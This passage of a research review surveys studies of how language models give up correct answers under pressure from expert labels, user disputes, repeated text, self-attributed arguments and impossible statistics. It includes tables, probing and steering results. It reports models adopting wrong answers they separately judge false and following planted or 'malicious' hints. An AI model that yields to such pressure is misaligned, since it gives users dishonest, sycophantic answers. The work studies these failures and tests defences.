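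Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared several signals before and after misleading pressure. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and a user then disputed each answer and proposed a wrong one. The model lost 30 of its 119 correct answers. Besides stated confidence, Tran measured the probability of the answer's words, a probe trained on first answers, and P(True). To obtain P(True), a researcher shows the model its current answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". These are the AUROCs for whether the current answer was correct:

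| Signal | Before pressure | After pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Internal probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Two good signals became much weaker after the user spoke. Tran proposes that the probe weakened because it tracks whether the model keeps its answer rather than whether the answer is true. The probe's value rose when Qwen2.5-7B was asked again and repeated an error, and when the model switched to the right answer after a correction. When Tran tested the probe on new questions, this pattern held in Llama-3-8B but not in four other models.

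P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 on the answers that the pressure had changed from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-7B therefore often gave the user's wrong answer but, in a separate check, assigned it a low probability of being true. This makes P(True) a promising way to detect a failure, though not to forecast one. Tran had also planned in advance to test whether the probe would predict correctness after misleading pressure better than stated confidence did. The probe's AUROC was only 0.06 higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

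### What an outside user could measure

Anyone can measure a model's sampled uncertainty by asking it the same question more than once. The user has to ask in separate conversations and leave out the colleague's opinion or web page, or the answers will already reflect it. Short answers are easy to compare, but with longer ones someone must decide whether differently worded replies mean the same thing.

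A few attempts reveal only substantial doubt. If a model gives the same answer every time, these are the largest chances of a different answer that would still be consistent with the result, at the usual 95% level:

| Identical answers in a row | Possible chance of a different answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 21 | up to 13% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

Token probabilities require only one response from the model, but most deployed systems do not provide them. Users can get them by running an open model themselves or by using a provider that returns them. P(True) also depends on these probabilities, though a user could approximate it by asking "true or false?" in many separate conversations and counting how often the model answers "true".

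Only a model's developer or someone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can examine its internal states. Training a probe also requires questions with known answers, and Tran's results suggest that a probe may behave differently from one model to another.

Someone using a closed model through an ordinary chat window can therefore only ask for a rating or repeat the question. Guo and colleagues' switch rates for GPT-5.4 imply that classifying the model as certain or uncertain from 50 attempts would predict switching with an AUROC ranging from 0.51 in medical diagnosis to 0.62 in business.

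## How far a source's apparent authority moves the answer

A source cue is easier to observe than a model's uncertainty because it appears in the prompt, but early evidence suggested that it wouldn't reveal much. In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024) had an advocate model recommend an answer to a judge model, which was Llama 2 70B, Mixtral or Falcon-40B. Newer models have long since replaced all three judges, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

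The researchers used eight sets of questions and varied whether the advocate gave an explanation, its level of expertise (one of five), and how confident the prompt said it was. The judges followed the advocate very often, whether or not its explanation was good. They were slightly more likely to follow it when its authority or stated confidence was greater.

The design may have hidden part of the effect of authority. Anagnostidis and Bulian counted every answer that matched the recommendation, including those the judge would have given anyway, and a judge that already follows nearly everyone can't follow an expert much more often. They also gave the judges levels of expertise, and low-level judges followed advocates of every level. High-level judges followed advocates more often as the advocate's level rose, until the top advocate influenced all the judges about equally. The advocate's level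 therefore mattered more to some judges than the overall effect suggests. The advocates also wrote their explanations in character, so a higher level could change the argument as well as the label.

### Four sources for the same wrong answer

Newer models can respond much more strongly to a label. In their September 2026 audit, Ravikiran and Vohra credited the same wrong option to another AI, a student, a majority or an expert, in a single sentence with no argument. These are the neutral-conditioned adoption rates:

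| Model | Another AI | Student | Majority | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| All four | – | – | 12.5% | 41.1% |

The expert had the most influence on every model, but the order of the other sources varied. Qwen3-32B followed an expert only slightly more often than it followed a student who had just guessed, while Claude almost never followed another AI.

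Following an expert can make the models more accurate. With a harmless filler sentence in the prompt, 49.9% of their usable answers were correct. This rose to 84.9% when an expert chose the right option and fell to 30.0% when an expert chose a wrong one. On those figures, an expert would improve the models' overall accuracy by being right more than about 36% of the time. The true threshold is probably higher, because the researchers picked the wrong options at random, and a real expert's mistakes would be more believable.

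The audit also described sources by their accuracy instead of their position. The stated accuracy affected Gemma's answers far more than those of GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-32B. All four models adopted more wrong answers from "a subject expert" than from a source that was right 90% of the time. Claude's rates were 37.0% and 20.3%, and Qwen3-32B's were 37.0% and 25.9%. Claude's gap is the only one where the margins of error don't overlap. An expert title with no stated accuracy therefore influenced the models at least as much as a stated accuracy of 90%.

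The 41.1% figure probably overstates what an English speaker would see. Four fifths of the questions were in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, and three of the four models had lower rates in English. Claude adopted an average of only 3.8% of the wrong answers in English across the four sources. Even if the expert had caused all of those adoptions, Claude's English rate for the expert would be about 15%, against 37.0% across all the languages. By the same calculation, Gemma's could be at most about 39%, against 66.0%. The difference may not be due to language, because the English questions came from a different collection and the models found them easier.

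### Students, residents and physicians

"Expert" covers a wide range of people, so *Who Endorsed It?* used four ranks in each field to test whether influence rises step by step with seniority. The researchers gave eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each prompt ended with a sentence saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was right.

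The table shows how wrong endorsements changed accuracy on one of the two medical question sets, MedQA, in percentage points:

| Model (accuracy with no endorsement) | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Board-certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B (54.3%) | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B (62.3%) | +2.4 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (52.3%) | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
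| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think (27.7%) | −7.4 | −11.7 | −18.1 | −18.5 |

Accuracy falls as the source's apparent authority rises, though less steadily than the researchers describe. For DeepSeek and Gemma, most of the drop comes at the last step, from resident to physician, where Olmo's accuracy hardly changes.

Qwen-2.5-14B did much better when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything. The model may have avoided that answer because a beginner endorsed it. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, since it lost 12.7 points when a first-year student endorsed the correct answer, far more than when the student endorsed a wrong one. But Qwen-2.5-14B also gained 6.2 points when the student was right, so part of its improvement may come from the extra sentence in the prompt. The study did not test this with a filler sentence.

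The endorser's rank made little difference when a model answered few questions correctly by itself, because even a low-ranked endorser's mistake removed most of its accuracy. DeepSeek answered only 27.6% of the algebra questions correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 20.9 points when a high school student endorsed a wrong answer and by 22.8 points when a professor did.

Models built to reason were similarly susceptible, but they had no opportunity to reason in this test. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models write anything first. This may be why Olmo, a reasoning model, scored barely above guessing on four-option questions. We can't tell from this result whether working through the problem would have protected Olmo.

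Senior sources also affected how sure the models were. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer on MedQA, the entropy of DeepSeek's answer probabilities fell by 0.261, meaning it favored one option more strongly. When a first-year student did so, the entropy rose by 0.131. The researchers conclude that authority makes models more confident in their errors. The measure also includes questions that DeepSeek still answered correctly, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. If the conclusion is right, checking a model's confidence after the endorsement would be least effective at catching errors caused by the most persuasive sources.

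Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), two of whom worked on the previous study, ran a follow-up on medical questions, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. For each question, they kept the wrong hint the same and changed the rank of the person it was attributed to. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer on 68 questions when the hint came from a first-year student, 117 when it came from a third-year student and 291 when it came from the chief resident. When the hint came from a physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 34% for Gemma-2-9B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B.

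Joswin and colleagues contrast this with *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), in which expertise changed how often models gave in by at most 4.4%. That study described people as beginner, intermediate or advanced instead of giving them professional titles. It also had users claim the expertise themselves and paired it with questions at random, so a statistics novice might comment on quantum computing. Any of these differences could explain the weaker effect, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

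### Experts, friends and other models

Language models are increasingly given one another's answers, so it matters whether they are influenced more by people than by other models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested this with Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes/no questions. The prompt reported that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, so it carried no information overall.

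These are the rates at which the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine supported it, alongside their error rates without any advice:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10% to 12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4% to 11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13% to 38% |

The last column matters because a model that would get a yes/no question wrong on its own will agree with a wrong group anyway. In reading comprehension, answers attributed to nine language models added only about 5 points to the error rate, while answers attributed to nine experts added about 25. Friends had about as much influence as language models, within 2 points on every set, so human sources had a clear advantage only when the prompt called them experts.

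Bajaj and Tiganj also tested models with two sources, one person and one language model, that always gave opposite answers. In reading comprehension, the tested models changed their answers in 7.1% of trials when the person was an expert and 4.1% when the person was a friend. When they did change, they sided with the expert 91% of the time and with the friend 40%. The results for multi-step reasoning were similar. So the person's label predicted which side a model would take if it changed its answer, but was a poor guide to whether it would change.

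### A common unit for different sources

Adoption rates make sources hard to compare, because the same influence can produce a large change on one question and a small one on another. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used a unit that avoids this. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the other answers together, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

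$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The researchers measured how much a hint raised the log-odds of the answer it named. A hint that adds 2 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. It would raise an answer with a 2% probability to only 13%, but it would raise one with a 30% probability to 76%, making it the most likely answer.

The study covered three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. Unlike the models in the medical experiments, they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered each of 800 exam questions hundreds of times without a hint and hundreds of times with each hint, so the researchers could estimate the probability of each answer by counting how often the model gave it. Each hint attributed an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Later tests attributed the answer to "a malicious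 actor trying to mislead you" instead.

The last column of the table applies Qwen's average shift to an answer that starts at 30%:

| Source | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma | A 30% answer in Qwen becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | +3.86 | +3.42 | 95% |
| Dog | +2.40 | +2.08 | 83% |
| Malicious actor | +0.44 | +0.44 | 40% |

A friend had almost the same effect as a dog. The order of the sources is reasonable, but the gaps between them are too small. A dog had more than 60% of a professor's influence in both models, so most of the professor's effect had little to do with being a professor. In one response, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Even a malicious actor's suggestion made the suggested answer more likely on average, although the effect varied widely between questions. Some responses rejected the suggestion because of the source's motives, and others treated it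 as an instruction.

Stating a source's accuracy as a number didn't work much better than naming the source. In another test, the prompt gave a predictor's accuracy, which varied from 0% to 100%. By Bayes' rule, a predictor that is right 25% of the time on a four-option question should have no influence, but it shifted Qwen by 2.70 and Gemma by 1.59. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The models could move away from an option when the prompt rejected it directly. For example, a professor who thought that the answer was not X lowered X by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models didn't infer from a very low stated accuracy that they should avoid the predictor's choice.

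An explicit warning reduced the source's influence but did not remove it. The researchers placed some hints in what looked like an excerpt from a question-and-answer website, then added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on it. This cut the dog's effect on Qwen from 2.01 to 0.99 and the professor's from 3.67 to 1.71, which is still nearly as large as the dog's effect without a warning.

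Training might explain why a dog has so much influence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues gave a tiny model invented questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one useless, and rewarded it equally for following either. The model learned to follow the useless source quite strongly, though less than the informative one, much as Qwen and Gemma follow the dog less than the professor. This shows only that such rewards could produce the pattern, because the researchers didn't have the training records of Qwen or Gemma. They also chose which stage of the tiny model's training to analyze partly because its curves resembled those of the real models.

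Log-odds also help explain how human experts can greatly shift a model's probabilities and still change only a minority of its answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. In reading comprehension, nine experts who were wrong shifted the log-odds toward their answer by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. A shift of 7.97 multiplies the odds by nearly 2,900, but a model that starts with a probability of 99.99% on the right answer would still give that answer a probability of 78% afterward.

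### Authority and knowledge inside the model

A label could work by making a model doubt what it knows, or by adding weight to the suggested answer without changing that knowledge. Joswin and colleagues looked for evidence in the internal states of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each state is a list of thousands of numbers, so the difference between two states can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

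The authority direction for each rank is the average change that its hint caused in the model's state. The knowledge direction is the average state on questions the model answered correctly without a hint, minus the average state on questions it got wrong. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In both models, the cosine similarity between authority and knowledge stayed between −0.15 and 0.15 at the layer (one of the model's successive processing steps) where the physician's answer overtook the correct one. The two directions were therefore nearly perpendicular.

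The small cosine suggests that a physician's hint doesn't simply put the model into the state it is in when it doesn't know the answer. That would fit the hint study, where a source added about the same amount to the log-odds whether the suggested answer began as unlikely or likely. But the small cosine is weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The knowledge direction also only separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, and doesn't identify the right answers.

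The authority directions match the behavior of the medical models, with the largest step again between the resident and the physician. The hints from the two students and the resident changed the state in similar ways, while the physician's hint changed it more and in a somewhat different direction.

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a hint can cause "knowledge erasure". They trained probes on prompts without hints to read the correct answer from the model's state. On questions where a physician's hint had flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

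The model may still have had the medical knowledge when the probe failed. Late in processing, the model's state has to contain the letter it is about to give, and the researchers looked only at questions where that letter was wrong. A probe that had learned to read the chosen letter would fail on exactly these questions, even if the knowledge were still there. In one of the paper's own examples, Gemma correctly identified all the features of a patient's condition and then picked the physician's option, which contradicted them. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B often gave a user's wrong answer but judged it probably false when asked separately, which also suggests that the knowledge can survive.

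*Who Endorsed It?* tested whether authority has its own direction in a model's internal states, which could then be removed. Models read correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high school student, with neither one named, and the average difference between the resulting states gave a direction for expertise. Subtracting this direction while a model was answering, a technique called steering, moved accuracy back toward its normal level on questions where a physician had endorsed a wrong answer. Adding it made low-ranking sources more persuasive. A direction found from writing style changed the response to a job title, which suggests that the models represent the two in related ways. But the comparison had no random direction as a control and covered only physicians who were wrong, so steering that made a model ignore all advice would also have improved accuracy.

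The follow-up study did include random controls, and its results are less encouraging. Joswin and colleagues recorded how a physician's hint changed the model's state on each question, then added that change to the state without a hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. Adding the average change across all questions worked no better than adding a random one. This is unsurprising, because the hints recommended different letters and averaging would have mixed their effects.

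In a second, more convincing test, the researchers took the average difference between the model's internal states after a physician's hint and after a first-year student's. They added it to the model's states after it had read a hint from a student or resident. The model should then have followed that hint more often, but its accuracy hardly changed. This conflicts with the steering result. The two studies derived their directions differently, one from writing style and the other from job titles, and intervened at different layers. Either difference might explain the conflict. It is still unclear whether models have a general trust direction that researchers can use to make them less trusting.

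### What a label can forecast

How well a source label predicts whether a model will adopt a wrong answer depends heavily on the model. Suppose half of a set of wrong answers are attributed to experts and half to majorities, and models adopt them at the rates Ravikiran and Vohra report. Predicting adoption from the label alone then gives an AUROC of 0.80 for Gemma-4-31B-it, 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.60 for Qwen3-32B and 0.59 for GPT-5.4. The same calculation for the yes/no questions, with experts and language models as the sources, gives 0.63 to 0.65. Although an expert was the most effective source for both Gemma and GPT-5.4, the label is a useful warning for Gemma and not much better than guessing for GPT-5.4.

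These figures also depend on the mix of sources. If the same system contained only students and majorities, the AUROC for Gemma would drop to about 0.56, because Gemma adopts wrong answers from the two at similar rates. The source label also can't separate the 66% of the expert's wrong answers that Gemma adopted from the 34% it didn't.

Something about the question itself must explain that difference, and the hint study found that it carries over from one source to another. Questions on which a dog moved the model a lot were usually the ones on which a friend did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across the three models. The professor's effect correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with the average effect of the dog and the friend. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues used this to predict how a model would respond to a source they hadn't yet tested on a given question. Predictions based only on the source's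 average effect were fairly poor. Adding the model's responses to the other two sources on the same question cut the error by a factor of roughly three to four.

Qwen's reaction to a hint from a friend helped predict its reaction even to a hint from a malicious actor. From 425 questions with a wrong hint, the researchers selected the fifth on which the friend's hint had moved Qwen most. On these, the malicious actor's hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 points, compared with 5.9 points on randomly selected questions with similar starting probabilities. Testing with a harmless hint from a friendly source can therefore show which answers are vulnerable, though this study needed hundreds of responses to each question.

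A source's authority also affects how sure a model has to be to resist it. Given Qwen's average shifts, a malicious actor's answer becomes more likely than not only if Qwen initially gives it a probability above about 39%. The threshold is about 8% for a dog and about 2% for a professor. These last two figures are rough, because the researchers found a steady shift only for answers that started between 10% and 90%. But they show why stated confidence is less useful for predicting resistance to an authoritative source. To predict whether Qwen will resist a professor, you would need to know whether it initially gives the professor's answer a 1% or a 3% chance, and most stated ratings are too coarse and too crowded near the top of the scale to show that difference.

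## Influence that does not depend on the source's authority

Expert labels make wrong answers more persuasive, but removing names and titles from everything a model reads would leave most of the problem in place. Models also abandon correct answers when a wrong one has no named source, when the same text appears twice, when the argument is attributed to them, and when an ordinary analyst quotes precise numbers. Checking only for impressive sources would miss all of these cases.

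### A wrong answer from nobody

Hu and Qu had six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answer a question, showed them six lines such as "The answer is B," and asked again. B was the wrong option that the model had rated most likely at the start. In the version without a speaker, the only introduction was a note that the text had appeared before the final answer. Other versions named people, experts or documents as the source:

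| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| An option that does not exist, no speaker | 15.2% |
| Wrong answer, numbered people ("Person 1") | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, named peers who are "fairly sure" | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer in a corrupted log | 67.7% |
| Wrong answer on an unknown web page | 74.8% |
| Wrong answer, panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
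| Wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

The speaker-free lines had 81% or 64% as much influence as the expert panel, depending on the baseline. The models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers when merely asked to double-check. The panel raised that rate by 69.1 points and the speaker-free lines raised it by 56.2, or 81% as much. But the models also abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers when the speaker-free lines endorsed the correct answer, and 15.7% when the panel did, so some flips must come from the disruption of seeing odd text, whatever it recommends. The abandonment rate was 40.8 points higher for wrong messages than for right ones without a speaker, and 63.7 points higher with the panel, which puts the remaining share at 64%.

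A model can abandon correct answers more often when the wrong answer has no stated speaker. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 60.9% of its correct answers when the wrong answer was attributed to numbered people and 91.8% when it was attributed to nobody. But attributing the wrong answer to numbered people raised the abandonment rate by 9.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.5 for Gemma-2-9B.

Hiding the answer options did not remove the effect either. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote their answers freely, they abandoned 75.4% of their correct answers after an assertion attributed to no one. The assertion accounts for only part of that figure, because the models abandoned about 49% when simply asked again. Attributing the assertion to the expert panel raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

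The models' initial confidence was generally a weak predictor of whether they would change their answers. Hu and Qu measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option and calculated how well it predicted flips for each combination of model and question set. The median AUROC was 0.62, with individual values from below 0.5 to about 0.9. Even when a model had given the correct option a probability above 0.99, the speaker-free lines changed its answer 52% to 70% of the time. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 with every answer, but Hu and Qu did not analyze these ratings, so the study doesn't show whether stated confidence would have predicted flips better.

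The presence of a contrary answer in the prompt would have predicted flips better than the answer's source. In an equal mix of trials with a wrong answer attributed to no one and trials with only a request to double-check, knowing the trial type would predict flips with an AUROC of about 0.80. Knowing whether the wrong answer was attributed to the expert panel or to no one is much less informative. An observer usually can't tell that an inserted answer is wrong, but can see that it contradicts what the model said without it.

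### Repetition and the number of sources

In the same two models, Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, either repeating the speaker-free line or giving each line a different named speaker:

| Correct answers abandoned after | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line each time, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

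The paper concludes that repeated text can imitate pressure from a majority, but its table supports only the narrower claim that the gap between the rows comes from the missing names. The line without a speaker's name did the most damage when it appeared once and less when it was repeated, so repetition can't explain the gap. A proper test of repetition would have the same speaker say the same thing twice.

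In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality, and each model had to choose between the two values. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no prior knowledge of them. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added source names to the tables.

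Each model's preferences were consistent. If a model preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to social media accounts, it also preferred agencies to social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. All of them also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

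This ranking collapsed when the less trusted side's table appeared twice. The researchers set a government agency against social media accounts and measured how far the average preference moved, in percentage points, compared with one table on each side:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One account, with two copies of the table | 30.0 |
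| Two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 |

Every model favored the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, even if one account had supplied both copies. When two accounts shared a single table, the models still favored the government's claim. This is close to the reverse of good reasoning, since a second account might add evidence but a second copy from the same account does not.

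Telling the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as it had given when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition in comparisons between government and social media sources from 33.2 points to 7.2, even though the training examples included only newspapers and individuals.

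In all of these experiments, models chose between two letters without reasoning first, and removing the duplicate would have solved the problem. Duplicates are harder to remove from real search results because several web pages can repeat one claim in different words.

Other models handle repetition much better. Zhang and colleagues, who had swapped the track records of conflicting sources, also varied where agreement came from. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed choices by 2.0 points. Having another speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by 58.7. A separate observation changed choices by 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. These models evidently respond to independent evidence and not just to the number of speakers. The difference from the table experiment might be due to the newer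 models or to the prompts, which described events and observers in prose.

However, Qwen3.5-27B was influenced by the order of the reports in the text, which was irrelevant. Changing that order while keeping the timing of the events the same moved its choices by 43.7 points. Swapping the sources' track records, the most relevant fact about them, moved its choices by only 0.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues increased the effect of the track records on Qwen3.5-27B without adding any evidence. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised it from 1.0 to 25.6 points across the full set of scenarios, and an organized record of the same facts, together with a general rule for weighing them, raised it to 64.4. The effect on Qwen3.5-9B never exceeded 0.6 points with either change. A source cue that has almost no influence in one prompt can therefore have a large effect in another, at least for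 some models.

### Reasoning credited to the model itself

A model may give extra weight to its own earlier output, even though that output has no professional title attached. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument, said that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. In one condition, they added that the reasoning "was produced by you in a separate earlier session."

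| Model | Flips, anonymous argument | Flips, "produced by you" | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 2.9 |

The sentence raised the flip rate in every model, by an average of 7.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B already flipped nearly as often as it could, so its small increase is weak evidence of how it treats its own work.

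The added sentence was true but misleading. It attributed the reasoning to the model's own response to the same question, but omitted that the researchers had told the model to argue for a wrong answer. A model could fairly take the argument for its own honest opinion from another occasion, and reasonably give it some extra weight because the source would be exactly as capable as itself. This extra weight also fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that Gemma 3 12B stuck to answers it believed were its own, although here that tendency worked against the correct answer.

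The experiment can't show whether the word "you" was what mattered. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared the attributed argument with an anonymous one, not with the same argument credited to a different model's earlier session. Any sentence that gave the argument a history might have had some of the same effect.

This attribution is a weak warning sign. In an equal mix of anonymous and self-credited arguments, it would predict flips with an AUROC of about 0.54 at the average flip rates, and 0.62 for Qwen3.5-4B. The larger risk comes from anonymous arguments. Llama-3.3-70B gave up three quarters of its correct answers after an argument with no stated author, though some of those flips might have happened if the researchers had only asked the question again.

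An argument's actual author had some effect on whether it persuaded a model, even when the prompt didn't reveal who wrote it. The researchers had the models challenge one another with anonymous ten-sentence arguments. The identity of the challenged model accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the identity of the author for 12.0%. Removing the author's name doesn't remove the author's effect, because it comes from the skill in the text. The models that were hardest to flip tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of the arguments that flipped the most models on a given question, compared with 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

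Nikeghbal and colleagues also found more hedging phrases in the first answers that models later abandoned than in those they kept. This hints that doubt expressed in ordinary prose, without any request for a confidence rating, may help predict whether a model will abandon its answer. They only described the difference between the two groups and did not test whether hedging could be used to make that prediction.

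### Statistics that look rigorous

Precise numbers can give an unimpressive source the influence of an expert. In the workplace chats that Pradhan and Goley created, the source under study was an analyst who disagreed with others in the thread, including a senior authority. The researchers kept the analyst's identity the same and changed how the analyst supported an estimate. They measured the result with the Source Preference Index (SPI):

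$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\text{estimate}-\text{consensus}}{\text{focal value}-\text{consensus}}$$

The estimate is the model's final number, the focal value is the analyst's number, and the consensus is the average of the other sources' numbers. Suppose the others put customer retention at 82% and the analyst puts it at 49%. A model that answers 82% has an SPI of 0, because the analyst's number had no effect on its answer. One that answers 49% has an SPI of 1, and one that answers 65.5%, halfway between the two numbers, has an SPI of 0.5.

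In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's margin of error, 48.97% to 49.03%, was suspicious. It still moved nearly all the way to the analyst's estimate, settling on 52% to 55% (an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91).

The SPI is comparable only between threads with the same pattern of agreement. If one of the three other sources switches to 49%, the consensus drops to 71%. If the model still answers 65.5%, its SPI falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though its answer is as close to the analyst's as before. Pradhan and Goley therefore base their main comparison on threads where the analyst stands alone.

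An SPI also can't distinguish trust in a source from the influence of a number in the prompt. To separate the two, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst gave only a claim, and 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics alongside a sensible method. The statistics evidently made the analyst look more credible.

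The earlier finding that impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones combines three scenarios with quite different results. The public health scenario is the most troubling. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical cases, although measurement error limits such correlations to about 0.75 and the highest published value is about 0.87. The table shows how often each model identified this flaw when reviewing the claim alone, followed by the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the chat, where an equal share would be 25%.

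| Model | Identified flaw alone | Share, method only | Share, valid statistic | Share, impossible statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen 32B | 93% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 75% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

The analyst influenced every model more with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. Inability to recognize the flaw is a poor explanation for this in five of the models. However, the review prompt told the models to look for statistical problems, and with that prompt they also criticized every valid claim. The identification rates cover only the flawed claims, so they don't show how often a model would have made the same complaint about a valid correlation.

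The stronger models did better in the retention scenario, where the models almost always caught the narrow margin of error when reviewing it alone. Claude Opus 4.5's share for the analyst was 60% with the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. On average, the impossible numbers did not raise the analyst's share for these three models, just as they wouldn't sway a careful reader, though individual answers like Sonnet's went badly wrong. The impossible numbers still raised the share somewhat for Haiku, Qwen and OLMo.

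Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist of the exact statistical tests to apply, and conclude that it produced blanket skepticism instead of discernment. Their numbers look more encouraging. In Opus, the checklist lowered SPI from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, so valid evidence lost influence but impossible evidence lost more. The gap between the two widened in all six models, although in Qwen and OLMo this was because both kinds of statistics gained influence and the valid kind gained more. The checklist isn't a practical defense, since whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

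### Rating an argument and answering a question

One study found models steadier than people in the face of source labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, 505 people rated the logic of news comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization or a false choice between two options. Each participant saw one label on every comment, or no label at all. These are the people's average ratings of the fallacious comments:

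| Label on the comments | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

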